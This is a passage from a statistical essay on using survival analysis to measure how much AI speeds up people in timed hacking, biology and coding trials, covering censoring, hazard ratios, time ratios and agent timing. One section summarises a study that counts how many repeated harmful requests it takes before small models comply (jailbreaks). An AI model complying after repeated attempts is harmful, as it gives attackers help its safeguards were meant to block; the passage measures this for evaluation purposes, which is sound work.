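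### The session limit and giving up

Keeping everyone in the curve does not solve the problem of participants who leave early, such as the person who went home at hour 4. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that people who leave have the same chance of later success as those who stay. When this is false, statisticians call the censoring informative, because leaving is evidence of how the person would have done. Kaplan and Meier warned in 1958 that the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

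A session limit easily passes that scrutiny because the researchers choose it in advance and it stops everyone after the same amount of time, regardless of skill. It can still bias the results if the organisers make exceptions, for example by giving ten more minutes to people who seem close to succeeding. Changing the limit during a study is also risky. If researchers lengthen the sessions when they switch to a better AI model, only people with the better model contribute to the part of the curve past the old limit.

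Quitting is different from running out of time, because people who are stuck are more likely to quit. Suppose each arm has 100 people and AI has no effect on anyone's ability. In each arm, 20 people would succeed in the first four hours, another 20 in the next four, and 60 not at all within the session. Everyone in the control arm stays to the end, and the estimated success rate is 40%. In the AI arm, 40 of the 60 run out of ideas to try with the model and leave at hour 4. That leaves 40 people, of whom 20 succeed. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls to 0.80 by hour 4 and then halves to 0.40, so the estimated success rate is 60%. The 20-percentage-point difference between the arms comes entirely from treating the people who quit as censored.

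If stuck participants quit the control arm instead, the same error would hide a real benefit of AI. Quitting can also bias the curve the other way when skilled participants leave because they are bored.

Researchers can't tell from the times alone whether participants' leaving was related to their chances of success. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model in which the two are unrelated can always reproduce the observed rates of success and departure, but so can many models in which they are related. Researchers need other records, such as scores on a skills test or the step each participant had reached. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises them to find out first what predicts leaving and whether it also predicts the outcome.

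If it does, researchers can use inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left. In the example, suppose the logs show that all 60 people who would fail were still on the first step at hour 4. A third of them stayed, so each of those 20 counts three times. The weighted group after hour 4 then has 80 members, of whom 20 succeed. The curve falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the estimated success rate is 40%, which is correct. The method fails if nobody like the quitters stayed, or if they left for reasons that the logs don't show.

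Researchers can calculate bounds without such records. The success rate in the AI arm is 40% if none of the 40 people who left would have succeeded, and 80% if all of them would have. A sensitivity analysis calculates the rate for assumptions between these two. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 60% assumes that half of those who left would have succeeded, and lowering that share by ten percentage points lowers the result by four. Researchers can then report how low the share would have to be for the benefit of AI to disappear. In the ten-person trial, where only one person left, the bounds are 40% and 50%.

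The biology trial had enough dropouts for this to matter, since 25 of its 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted people who hadn't completed a task as failures when they compared success rates. The gap in the cell-culture task narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, it was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). But attendance, like finishing, comes after randomisation. In each arm, 64 people met the attendance standard, so AI had little effect on how many stayed, but it could still have affected which people stayed.

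The published counts put bounds on the AI arm's lead in this task. Among the people who fell short on attendance, 11 in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm had not succeeded. If none of the 11 would have succeeded with full attendance and all of the 10 would have, the AI arm would still lead by 0.4 percentage points. If all of the 11 and none of the 10 would have succeeded, it would lead by 28 points. So incomplete attendance alone can't reverse the result, although the AI arm's lead could still be due to chance.

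### When quitting is part of the answer

Real attackers give up too. If researchers want to know how many people would break in within a day when free to stop, they should count someone who quits as not having broken in, rather than as missing data. Quitting is then a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event of interest from happening. The usual medical example is a patient who dies of another cause before the disease returns.

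For competing events, researchers use the cumulative incidence, the share of everyone who started that has succeeded by a given time. At each success, they multiply the share of people who have neither succeeded nor quit by the fraction of those people who succeed at that moment:

F(t) = sum of G(tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ over all success times tᵢ up to t,

where G(tᵢ) is the share still working just before tᵢ. In the ten-person trial, seven people are still working just before hour 5. The success at that hour adds 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.1. Each of the other three successes also adds 0.1, so the total is 40%. With no other censoring before the limit, this is the same as the raw count.

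*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes a Kaplan-Meier estimate as the probability in an "ideal world" without the competing events. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 43% is therefore an estimate of the probability of success if nobody gave up, and it assumes that quitting is unrelated to later success. According to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, no one can test that assumption, and cumulative incidence doesn't require it.

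Both questions can matter, depending on the attacker. A curious amateur may give up after an hour, so cumulative incidence is a suitable measure. A criminal gang with a valuable target may work in shifts for weeks, so researchers need to estimate what would have happened if nobody had quit, using weighting or bounds to account for participants who left. Neither figure transfers directly to real attackers, because paid volunteers quit for their own reasons, such as boredom or other commitments.

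Treating quitting as a competing event also accounts for AI's possible effect on persistence. Aguirre and colleagues found the most uplift for novices at the start of an attack. They think AI access gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, and they advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. If AI raises success partly by keeping people from quitting, an analysis that estimates success as if nobody quit will omit that part of the effect. Cumulative incidence includes it but doesn't separate it from the effect of better hacking.

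### Refusals and platform failures

Drug-trial statisticians use the term "intercurrent events" for things that happen after treatment starts and change what a result means. Training material from ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, distinguishes these events from data that are missing because someone withdrew from the study. Researchers choose how to treat each kind of intercurrent event based on the question they want to answer.

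Model refusals are the main case in AI trials. Half of the people with AI in the RAND trial had at least one query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. If a trial is meant to measure how much a model helps attackers as its developer released it, refusals are part of the effect, so the clock should keep running and everyone should stay in the analysis. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* lists this as the "treatment policy" strategy.

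A government may instead want to know what the same model could do without safeguards. This is a "hypothetical" strategy, because it concerns a situation in which the model did not refuse. One way to estimate it is to censor people at their first refusal, but refusals are probably not random. Censoring understates success if refusals come mostly when someone is close to a working attack, because it removes the people most likely to succeed. It overstates success if most refusals go to novices who phrase requests clumsily. Fleming (2025) objects to using hypothetical strategies for the main result of a trial, because they rely on events that occur after randomisation.

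It is better to run the trial under the conditions the question is about. In Hong and colleagues' study, the AI arm had access to models with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. A trial to measure the effect of refusals could randomise people to models with or without safeguards.

A platform failure can bias the results if it is related to how close participants were to success. A power cut that ends the session for a few people at random is ordinary censoring, and only makes the estimates less precise. If a practice target crashes because of what a participant did to it, however, that participant may be closer to success than the rest, in which case censoring such people would make the estimated success rate too low. If the target can be restored to its state before the crash, the researchers can pause the clock and let the person continue, though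 the pause also gives the person time to think.

An outage at the AI provider affects only the AI arm. Researchers can leave the clock running if they want to include the provider's reliability in the effect of AI, or stop it if they want to measure the effect of the model alone. They should choose before the trial, as with the rules for starting and stopping the clock.

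## Which number best expresses a difference in speed?

Two survival curves can differ in many ways, and each measure of speed captures only some of them. The invented example from earlier has two arms of ten people and a 240-minute limit. Here, only the second arm has AI. Six people in each arm succeeded, at 35, 55, 80, 110, 150 and 200 minutes in the control arm and at 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 55 minutes in the AI arm.

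| Measure | Control arm | AI arm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% | No difference |
| Median time | 150 minutes | 40 minutes | 110 minutes less |
| Time ratio | – | – | About 3.7 |
| Hazard ratio | – | – | About 1.5 |
| Restricted mean time, up to 240 minutes | 159 minutes | 113 minutes | 46 minutes less |

All of these figures are correct. The success rate compares the curves only at minute 240, where they meet. The time ratio comes from matching successes by rank. The first success in the control arm took 3.5 times as long as the first in the AI arm, and the ratio for later pairs is between 3.6 and 4. The restricted mean time also includes the four people in each arm who never succeeded, counted at 240 minutes each, which makes the difference smaller.

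The hazard ratio averages over the whole session. It is only 1.5 because nobody in the AI arm succeeded after minute 55, while people in the control arm kept succeeding until minute 200. Because there were so few people, the ratio's 95% interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 4.6.

### Hazard ratio and success rate

Suppose now that the control arm has a constant hazard, that 20% of its participants succeed within eight hours, and that AI doubles the hazard. The success rate with AI is then 36%. It falls short of 40% because some of the people who would have succeeded later in the session have already succeeded, and nobody can succeed twice. Whenever the hazard ratio stays constant, the AI arm's survival curve is the control arm's curve raised to the power of that ratio:

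S_AI(t) = S_control(t)^HR.

Here 80% of the control arm have not succeeded by hour 8, and 0.8² is 0.64. The same calculation gives the results for longer sessions.

| | 8 hours | 24 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, control arm | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| Success rate, AI arm | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 25 | 10 |
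| Restricted mean time, control arm | 7.2 hours | 17.5 hours | 32.0 hours |
| Restricted mean time, AI arm | 6.5 hours | 13.2 hours | 17.7 hours |
| Hazard ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Time ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ratio of success rates falls from 1.8 with eight-hour sessions to 1.1 with 80-hour sessions, although AI has the same effect on the hazard throughout. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the control arm catches up given enough time. Two teams testing the same model on the same kind of people could therefore report that AI raises the success rate by 80% or by 11%, depending on session length.

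Readers often mistake a hazard ratio for a ratio of success rates. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) documents this mistake in medicine. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. A hazard ratio of 2 raises the success rate from 1% in the control arm to 1.99% in the AI arm, but from 20% to 36% when one person in five in the control arm succeeds. The increase is about one percentage point in the first case and 16 in the second, so anyone estimating how many more attackers will get in needs the control arm's success rate as well as the hazard ratio.

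The formula can also be reversed to estimate a hazard ratio from two success rates. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives the relationship: a constant hazard ratio equals the logarithm of one arm's survival probability divided by the logarithm of the other's, at any time. The two success rates in the biology trial's cell-culture task, 68.8% and 55.3%, would correspond to a hazard ratio of about 1.4. This estimate depends on the assumption that the ratio was constant, which two success rates can't confirm.

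A constant hazard ratio can also be read without logarithms, as the chance that a randomly chosen person with AI succeeds before a randomly chosen person without it, if both work until they succeed. *Long Run Non-Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* explains the conversion. The chance is HR/(1 + HR), so a hazard ratio of 2 means that the person with AI finishes first two times out of three. This probability does not show how much sooner they finish.

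### The Cox model

Researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio with the Cox proportional hazards model, named after the statistician David Cox. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βZ),

where Z is 1 for someone in the AI arm and 0 for someone in the control arm. The control arm's hazard, h₀(t), can have any shape, and the model leaves it unspecified. The hazard ratio is e^β. Since β doesn't depend on t, the model assumes that AI multiplies the hazard by the same factor in the first minute and in the last. This is the proportional-hazards assumption.

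The model estimates the ratio from the order in which people succeed. In the ten-person example, six people in the AI arm and nine in the control arm were still working just before minute 40. If the hazard ratio is r, the chance that the next success comes from the AI arm is 6r/(6r + 9). That is 40% if AI makes no difference and 57% if it doubles the hazard. The next success came from the AI arm, which slightly favors a doubling over no difference. The model multiplies the corresponding chances for all the successes, and its estimate is the ratio that makes the observed order most likely. As in a Kaplan-Meier curve, people who run out of time count as still working until they stop.

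The estimate depends only on the order of the times, so it would not change if every time in the example were ten times as long, or if the slow times were stretched much more than the fast ones. This is useful when the shape of the hazard is unknown, but it also means that a hazard ratio alone does not show how much time AI saves.

In a hacking trial, a hazard ratio above 1 means that people with AI succeed sooner. Readers used to medical trials may misread this, because a ratio below 1 usually favors the treatment there.

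### Why doubling the hazard is not doubling the speed

Suppose AI halves the time that everyone needs. After two hours, a person with AI has got as far as they would have got in four hours without it. Their hazard is the control hazard at hour 4, and it counts double because they are moving through the task at twice the pace:

h_AI(t) = 2 × h₀(2t).

If the control hazard is constant, the hazard ratio is 2. If the control hazard rises in proportion to time, it is twice as high at hour 4 as at hour 2, so the hazard ratio is 4. If the control hazard falls, the hazard ratio is less than 2.

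The Weibull distribution covers all three cases. Its survival curve is S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k), and the shape k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Under a Weibull model,

hazard ratio = (time ratio)^k.

Jachno, Heritier and Wolfe (2021), in *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects*, give the same relationship in logarithms.

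| Shape k | Control hazard | Hazard ratio if AI halves the time | Time ratio if the hazard ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 | Constant | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to time | 4 | 1.4 |

A hazard ratio of 2 could mean that AI cuts the time to a quarter, or that it saves less than a third of it. Trials with participants of very mixed ability will tend to resemble the first row, where the hazard ratio understates the speed-up from AI. Tasks with long preparation will tend to resemble the last row. Without the curves, a reader can't convert a published hazard ratio into a speed-up.

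Accelerated failure time models estimate the time ratio directly. In these models, as *Survival Analysis Part II* explains, a treatment stretches or shrinks the survival curve along the time axis by a constant factor. For a time ratio φ,

S_AI(t) = S_control(φt).

Plotting the curves on a logarithmic time axis is a quick check of whether AI changes times by a constant factor, because the AI curve should then look like the control curve moved sideways. The ten-person example passes, with factors between 3.5 and 4.0 at every step, but it badly violates the proportional-hazards assumption. If AI has any effect, both assumptions can hold only under a Weibull model, so researchers have to choose one and check it.

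*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates how much an AI agent speeds up people reproducing the results of scientific papers. It regresses the logarithm of each session's duration on whether the person had the agent, with separate terms for every person and every paper. Working without the agent raised the logarithm by 0.7485, so manual sessions took about e^0.7485, or 2.1, times as long. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.8 for this factor. Sessions were capped at 180 minutes, and the regression treated capped sessions as if they had finished then. Only manual sessions reached the cap, so the true factor is probably higher. An accelerated failure time model could have entered those sessions as "more than 180 minutes" instead.

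It is a strong assumption that AI speeds everyone up by the same factor. The assumption fails if AI saves everyone two hours, because fast people then speed up by a larger factor than slow people. The factor also has no sensible value for someone who would never have succeeded without AI.

### When AI's effect changes during a session

AI help could easily be uneven. A model may get people through the opening steps quickly and then have little to offer on the hard part. Suppose, in another invented example, that the control arm has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and that AI triples it for the first two hours and then makes no difference. In a very large trial, the Cox model would give these results:

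| Session limit | Estimated hazard ratio | Success rate, control arm | Success rate, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.0 | 18% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 1.7 | 55% | 70% |
| 24 hours | 1.4 | 91% | 94% |

The AI had the same effect in all three trials. The estimate falls because the longer sessions add successes from hours in which AI had no effect. After hour 2, the AI arm's curve is four hours ahead of the control arm's, so a fixed head start describes the effect better than any ratio.

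AI could also slow people at first by suggesting wrong routes that look promising, then help once they have learned which suggestions to ignore. The hazard ratio would then start below 1 and end above it, and an average near 1 would hide both effects. Such reversals happen in medicine. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients in which a kidney transplant multiplied the risk of death by 2.8 in the first weeks and by 0.3 after a year.

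Jachno and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in cancer trials lasting up to 50 months. In one set, the treatment cut the hazard by a third, but only after a lag. With a ten-month lag, 65% of events came before the treatment began to work if the control hazard was constant, and 71% if it was falling. The hazard ratio, the time ratio and the difference in restricted mean time all moved towards no effect. A hacking trial has the same weakness if AI helps mainly with the later steps of an attack, because the fastest participants may already have finished.

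*Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* describes a lung cancer trial in which the hazard ratio suggested a larger benefit than the difference in medians did. The hazard ratio was 0.75. With constant hazards and a control median of 4.3 months, that would imply a median of 5.7 months on the drug, but the observed median was 4.5. The two curves were intertwined for the first four months, so the benefit behind the hazard ratio came almost entirely after the median.

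### Hernán's objections

When an effect changes over time, researchers can estimate a separate hazard ratio for each hour. In an influential commentary, "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios" (2010), the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that these separate ratios can also mislead. Hernán's example was a large trial of hormone therapy, where the overall hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.24. As Abrahamowicz and colleagues recount, the ratio was 1.81 in the first year and had fallen to about 0.70 after six years. The overall figure therefore depends on how long the trial lasted. The later ratios may not show a protective effect either, because the people being compared are no longer alike.

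Randomisation makes the arms comparable at the start. By year six, the treatment may have removed more of the vulnerable people from the treated arm than from the other, leaving hardier survivors in the treated arm. Statisticians call this kind of unmeasured difference frailty. In a hacking trial, frailty is mostly skill that the researchers didn't measure, and the more skilled participants leave the comparison early because they succeed.

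Bartlett and colleagues work through an example with two groups of equal size, which is easy to adapt to hacking. In the hacking version, half the participants are skilled and have a hazard of 0.25 per hour without AI, and the other half have a hazard of 0.05. AI doubles both hazards.

| Hour | Skilled share of those still working, control arm | Skilled share of those still working, AI arm | Hazard ratio at that moment |
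|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 31% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 17% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1% | Almost none | 1.9 |

AI doubles every individual's hazard throughout, but the hazard ratio between the arms falls to 1.4 and then recovers as both arms run out of skilled people who haven't yet succeeded. A researcher who looked only at the first eight hours would conclude that AI's help fades. A Cox model fitted to an eight-hour trial would give a hazard ratio of about 1.7. Dumas and Stensrud point out that the ratio for a whole population can lie outside the range of the ratios in its subgroups. Here the ratio is 2 in both subgroups but lower in the population as a whole.

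The time ratio avoids this problem in this example. AI halves everyone's time, skilled or not, so the whole curve shrinks along the time axis by a factor of exactly two, whatever the mix of people. This is a good reason to prefer the time ratio for claims about speed, as long as it is plausible that AI changes everyone's time by the same factor.

Defenders of the hazard ratio accept the critics' arithmetic but dispute their conclusion. Bartlett and colleagues note that Hernán's own textbook, written with James Robins, defines a population causal effect as a contrast between a whole population's outcomes under each treatment. Each arm's hazard can be calculated from its survival curve, so the ratio of the two hazards meets this definition. It is an effect on the population's success rate per hour, not on any one person's. *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (2023) likewise argues that critics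 have constrained the causal interpretation too tightly. Dumas and Stensrud reply that a causal effect compares the same people under two treatments, which the later hazards don't do.

This disagreement doesn't matter much for a trial report, because both camps agree that nobody should read the ratio as the effect on an individual and that differences in survival probability are easier to interpret.

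A hidden trait that raises some people's hazard can shrink the Cox model's estimate of the hazard ratio, and the shrinkage depends on how strong the trait is and how many people have the event. In simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, the true hazard ratio was 2 and half the people had such a trait. When the trait doubled the hazard, the average estimate was 1.97. When it raised it tenfold, the average estimate was about 1.5 if 57% of participants had events, and 1.9 if only 14% did. They regard the extreme cases as unrealistic for epidemiology, and cite a review of 27 large trials, mostly of heart disease, that found no systematic shrinkage.

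Large differences in speed between participants and high success rates both push the hazard ratio towards 1. Hacking trials can have both, since a study that mixes novices with professionals may contain tenfold differences in speed, and most participants succeed on easier targets. Researchers can limit the problem by measuring skill beforehand and comparing people of similar skill. The hazard ratio then applies within skill levels.

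### Restricted mean time

The restricted mean time avoids both assumptions. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of min(T, t*), where t* is a chosen horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve from zero to t*. In a hacking trial, it is the average time people spend before they succeed, with each person's time capped at t*. The difference between two arms is the area between their curves, in minutes or hours that a defender can compare with a response time.

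If everyone either succeeds or works until the horizon, researchers can average the capped times directly. In the ten-person control arm, the six successes total 630 minutes and the four unfinished sessions add 960, for an average of 159 minutes per person. If some people leave early for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, researchers need the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve instead.

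Royston and Parmar compare the restricted mean with the hazard ratio, the median and the difference in survival at one time point on nine criteria, such as ease of interpretation and freedom from the proportional-hazards assumption. The restricted mean meets eight and the hazard ratio three. They were advocating the restricted mean and chose the criteria, but the weaknesses they list for the other measures are real. For instance, the median reflects only one point on the curve and can't be observed if fewer than half the participants succeed during the trial. In the constant-hazard example, the medians are 24.9 and 12.4 hours, so an eight-hour trial would end before either was reached.

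The restricted mean fails only one criterion, because it needs a horizon and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. In the constant-hazard example, AI halves the time people need, but with an eight-hour horizon it saves only 43 minutes out of 7.2 hours, because most people in both arms are still working at hour 8 and each of them counts as eight hours. With an 80-hour horizon, the saving is 14.3 hours. A small saving in restricted mean time can therefore accompany a large speed-up when few people succeed. Researchers should fix the horizon in advance, as they do the rules for the clock.

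In the example where AI tripled the hazard for two hours, the time saved is 1.5 hours with an eight-hour horizon and levels off at 3.0 hours as the horizon grows. But the hazard ratio falls towards 1 as sessions get longer, which makes the benefit seem to disappear.

### A protocol for timed code repair

*Helpful or Harmful?* applies several of these methods to defenders. In its planned main experiment, 60 freelance developers will repair vulnerable code, with 30 minutes for each task. Each developer will do two scored tasks with an AI model and two without, in a balanced order, so the design compares each person's work with and without the model.

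Biolo and colleagues, who wrote the protocol, plan to fit a Cox model with a frailty term for each participant:

h(t) = h₀(t) × u × e^(βZ).

The term u multiplies a person's hazard in all of their sessions. A skilled developer might have a u of 3 and a weak one a u of 0.3. Without u, the model would treat four sessions by one person as sessions by four unrelated people, and its estimate of the result's uncertainty would usually be wrong.

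The frailty term also changes the meaning of the hazard ratio, which now compares the same person with and without AI. For the mixed group in the example above, a model with frailty terms is meant to estimate the individual ratio of 2, while a plain Cox model would give about 1.7. Two teams could report these two numbers for the same effect, so each has to say which kind of ratio it estimated.

The event in this model is the participant's final submission of code that compiles, whether or not the fix is correct. A developer who quickly accepts a bad patch from the AI counts as fast, so the hazard ratio could favour AI because the AI encourages careless submissions. The researchers measure quality separately, with hidden security tests that run once at the end. To time correct fixes, they could count only submissions that pass those tests as events and treat a wrong final submission as a competing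 event. Capture-the-flag trials mostly avoid this problem because the checker accepts only the right answer and the participant can try again.

In the 20-minute pilot, the mean time was 13.82 minutes across 16 sessions with AI and 15.59 minutes across 16 sessions without it. The medians were 13.98 and 18.00 minutes. However, seven sessions timed out with AI, compared with five without it. People with AI seem to have submitted either early or not at all, so the survival curves may have crossed and a single hazard ratio could be misleading. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 1.8-minute difference between the means is smaller than its standard error of about two minutes.

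The pilot's means are restricted means with a 20-minute horizon if every session without a submission counts as 20 minutes. The protocol also allows participants to end a task early. Those sessions should count as the full time limit if quitting is treated as failure, but they require weighting or bounds if quitting is treated as missing data. The main study's 30-minute means will be comparable with the pilot's only if the researchers recalculate them with a 20-minute horizon.

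Survival methods can also time attacks on AI models themselves. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) counted how many times a harmful request had to be repeated before a model complied (a jailbreak). It tested 60 requests on each of three small models, with up to ten attempts per request. By the tenth attempt, one model had complied with about half of the requests, and the other two with no more than a tenth.

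Topol compared the curves without a Cox model, which is reasonable for a first look. It reports a median of two attempts for one of the resistant models, but that model's survival curve was still at 90% after ten attempts, so the median can only describe the few requests that succeeded. It also interprets a falling hazard in the weakest model as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. Frailty is a simpler explanation, since the easier requests succeed first and only the difficult ones remain.

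### What to print

A trial report should include the survival curves for both groups, with the number of people still working marked at regular times, because readers can recover most of the other measures from them. Which numbers to report alongside the curves depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to print |
|---|---|
| More people succeed by a certain time | Success rate in each arm at the session limit and at an earlier time chosen in advance, and the difference |
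| AI saves time within a session | Restricted mean time in each arm, the difference, and the horizon |
| AI makes people a certain number of times as fast | Time ratio, and evidence that the curves differ by a roughly constant factor |
| AI raises the rate of success | Hazard ratio, the session limit, a check of proportionality, and any adjustment for skill or frailty |

Every comparison needs an uncertainty interval. The difference in restricted mean time is a good default primary outcome for a trial about speed, because it assumes no particular shape for the survival curves or for AI's effect. A time ratio is a better headline figure when the curves support it, since it depends less on the session limit. Reports should not give a hazard ratio alone or describe it as "times faster".

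Planning more than one measure also protects a study if one of them turns out to be unusable. *frb100-40 After Two Decades* (2026), which timed two versions of a search program, planned a Cox model, restricted means and a separate model of success rates. All 800 test runs succeeded, which left no differences in success rate to model. The Cox model still produced a hazard ratio of 0.967 (95% interval 0.915 to 1.023), which rules out any large advantage for the new version.

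For the ten-person arms at the start of this section, a report could state that 6 of 10 participants in each arm succeeded within 240 minutes (60%, 95% interval 26% to 88%). Restricted mean time up to 240 minutes was 159 minutes without AI and 113 with it, a difference of 46 minutes (95% interval from about 46 minutes slower with AI to 138 minutes faster). Participants who succeeded with AI took roughly a quarter as long as those who succeeded without it, but a trial this small can't rule out that AI made people slower on average.

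## Whose time counts when AI does part of the work?

A survival curve needs one time for each participant. When an agent carries out part of the attack, each participant has several possible times, and the choice among them can change whether AI appears to help or harm.

Elapsed time is the wall-clock time from the start until the attacker reaches the objective. Active human time counts only the minutes the person spends working on the attack. Machine running time is how long the agent runs, summed across agents if there are several. Cost combines the person's work and the machine's in one figure.

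### One attack, four clocks

Suppose a skilled person needs four hours to break into a practice target by hand. With AI, the same person starts an agent at once, spends a total of 30 minutes instructing it and checking its work, and does something else the rest of the time. The agent reaches the objective after running for five hours. The person's time costs $100 an hour and the agent's costs $20.

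| Clock | By hand | With the agent | By hand ÷ with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 hours | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| Active human time | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 8 |
| Machine running time | None | 5 hours | – |
| Cost | $400 | $150 | 2.7 |

From this result, one could accurately report either that AI made the person eight times as fast or that the attack took 25% longer with AI.

Active human time measures the labour an attack requires. In an eight-hour day this person could carry out two attacks by hand, or start and supervise 16 with agents if the agents can run in parallel and switching between them takes no time. Elapsed time determines whether an attack finishes before the target is patched. If the target's owner installs a fix four and a half hours after the start, the attack by hand succeeds and the agent's attack fails.

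Machine running time matters mostly because it adds to the cost of an attack, which is important to attackers who need to make a profit. Running time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) is a steadier measure of how much work an agent did.

The ranking by elapsed time can reverse for longer attacks because people stop to sleep. Someone who works from nine to five and needs 16 hours finishes at five on the second afternoon, 32 hours after starting. An agent that starts at the same time and needs 20 hours finishes at five in the morning, 12 hours before the person, even though it worked for longer.

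The session limit should use the same clock as the analysis. With a limit of four and a half hours, the agent's attack in the table would be right-censored if the limit applied to elapsed time, but would succeed with four hours left if it applied to active human time. Mixing the clocks is worse because it can make the censoring informative. If researchers stop everyone after eight elapsed hours but analyse active human time, a person who worked throughout has a censored time of eight hours, while a person who left nearly everything to an agent might have one of 40 minutes. People may delegate more when an attack is going well, or when they have run out of ideas, and either would link their censoring time to their chance of success.

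If a trial limits only active human time, participants can leave agents running for days without that time counting toward the limit. The trial also needs a cap on elapsed time, tokens or spending, preferably one that few participants reach.

### Where the clock starts

An attacker may have to learn a technique, set up tools and do reconnaissance (finding out what runs on the target) before attacking. AI may help with some of these phases much more than with others. Here are invented figures for a beginner's active human time.

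| Phase | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the technique | 10 hours | 1 hour | 2.9 |
| Setting up tools | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.3 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.1 |
| Attack | 3 hours | 3 hours | 1.0 |

If the researchers teach the technique and supply the tools before the clock starts, they will find almost no effect of AI on this person. They can also overstate the effect by providing an agent that is ready to use, because the trial then leaves out the hours it may take to configure one.

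For a beginner's first attack, the clock should start before they start learning. Someone who attacks many similar targets learns and sets up only once. Over 20 targets, the person in the table averages 4.6 hours per target without AI and 3.6 with it, a ratio of about 1.3. In a race against a patch, the clock starts when the flaw or its fix becomes public, because that is when the defenders' time starts. An attacker who has already built the tools and listed the targets spends no time on preparation after that point.

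A one-day trial can't include weeks of learning, but researchers can log each phase separately so that readers can choose when to start counting time.

### Breaks, waiting and late checks

An agent keeps working while the attacker using it takes a break. If both attackers in the first example take 45 minutes for lunch, the attack by hand takes 4 hours 45 minutes of elapsed time, and the agent's attack still takes 5 hours. Subtracting lunch from both would give 4 hours and 4 hours 15 minutes, which leaves out 45 minutes of the agent's work. Researchers who want to exclude breaks from elapsed time therefore have to pause the agents as well.

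Time spent waiting for an agent is harder to classify. Reading its output as it appears is work, but keystroke logs can't distinguish that from reading email with the same window open. Some teams might count time as idle after a few minutes without typing. That rule also has to apply to the control arm, where someone reading a manual doesn't type either.

Another error arises when researchers check the objective only at intervals. Suppose a program checks the target once an hour, and the researchers record the time of the check that finds success. Successes at 20 and 40 minutes are both recorded as 60 minutes, so a twofold difference disappears. Successes at 50 and 70 minutes are recorded as 60 and 120, so a ratio of 1.4 becomes 2. Such times are interval-censored, meaning that they are known only to lie between two checks. If the checks are at times a and b, the analysis can use the probability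 that success came between them, S(a) − S(b), where S is the survival curve, instead of an exact time.

The person can cause the same delay. An agent might read the secret file at hour 3, but its user might not check on it and submit the answer until hour 5. Submission has other faults as the event to time, as the code-repair protocol showed, but here the choice between the two times depends on what the attacker does next. The attack has reached its objective at hour 3 if the agent can continue to the next stage alone, but the useful time is five hours if the agent has to wait for a decision.

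### Several agents at once

An attacker can also point several agents at one target and use whichever succeeds first. Suppose each agent has a constant hazard and needs five hours on average. If five agents succeed or fail independently, their hazards add, so the first success comes after one hour on average. This cuts average elapsed time by four-fifths without increasing average machine time, which is still five hours.

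Real agents that all run on the same model are unlikely to be independent, because they will tend to get stuck at the same places. In the extreme case, all five take the same route, so the attack still takes five hours but uses 25 machine hours. There may also be a minimum time. If every successful run includes three hours of unavoidable scanning, adding agents can't bring the time below three hours. A trial that allows parallel agents should therefore report how many each person ran, since the time from one agent doesn't predict the time from five.

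When the agents work on different targets, it is hard to divide the person's time among them. Someone who supervises five agents from nine until two has worked for five hours. Recording five hours for each target would give 25 hours of labour and make the AI arm look slow because its members worked on several targets at once.

### Why METR changed its experiment

METR, a non-profit that researches AI capabilities, ran into this problem in a study of software developers (METR, 2026). In the study, 57 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Some found it hard to time their work with agents because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. METR concluded that the time records were unreliable for developers who used several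 agents at once.

METR considered selection a more serious problem. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour since its first study, which probably made people choosier.

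The first study, with data from early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). In the new data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). The time ratios are about 1.2 and 1.04. METR thinks these results probably underestimate the speed-up, because the people and tasks with most to gain from AI were missing. It considers them very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

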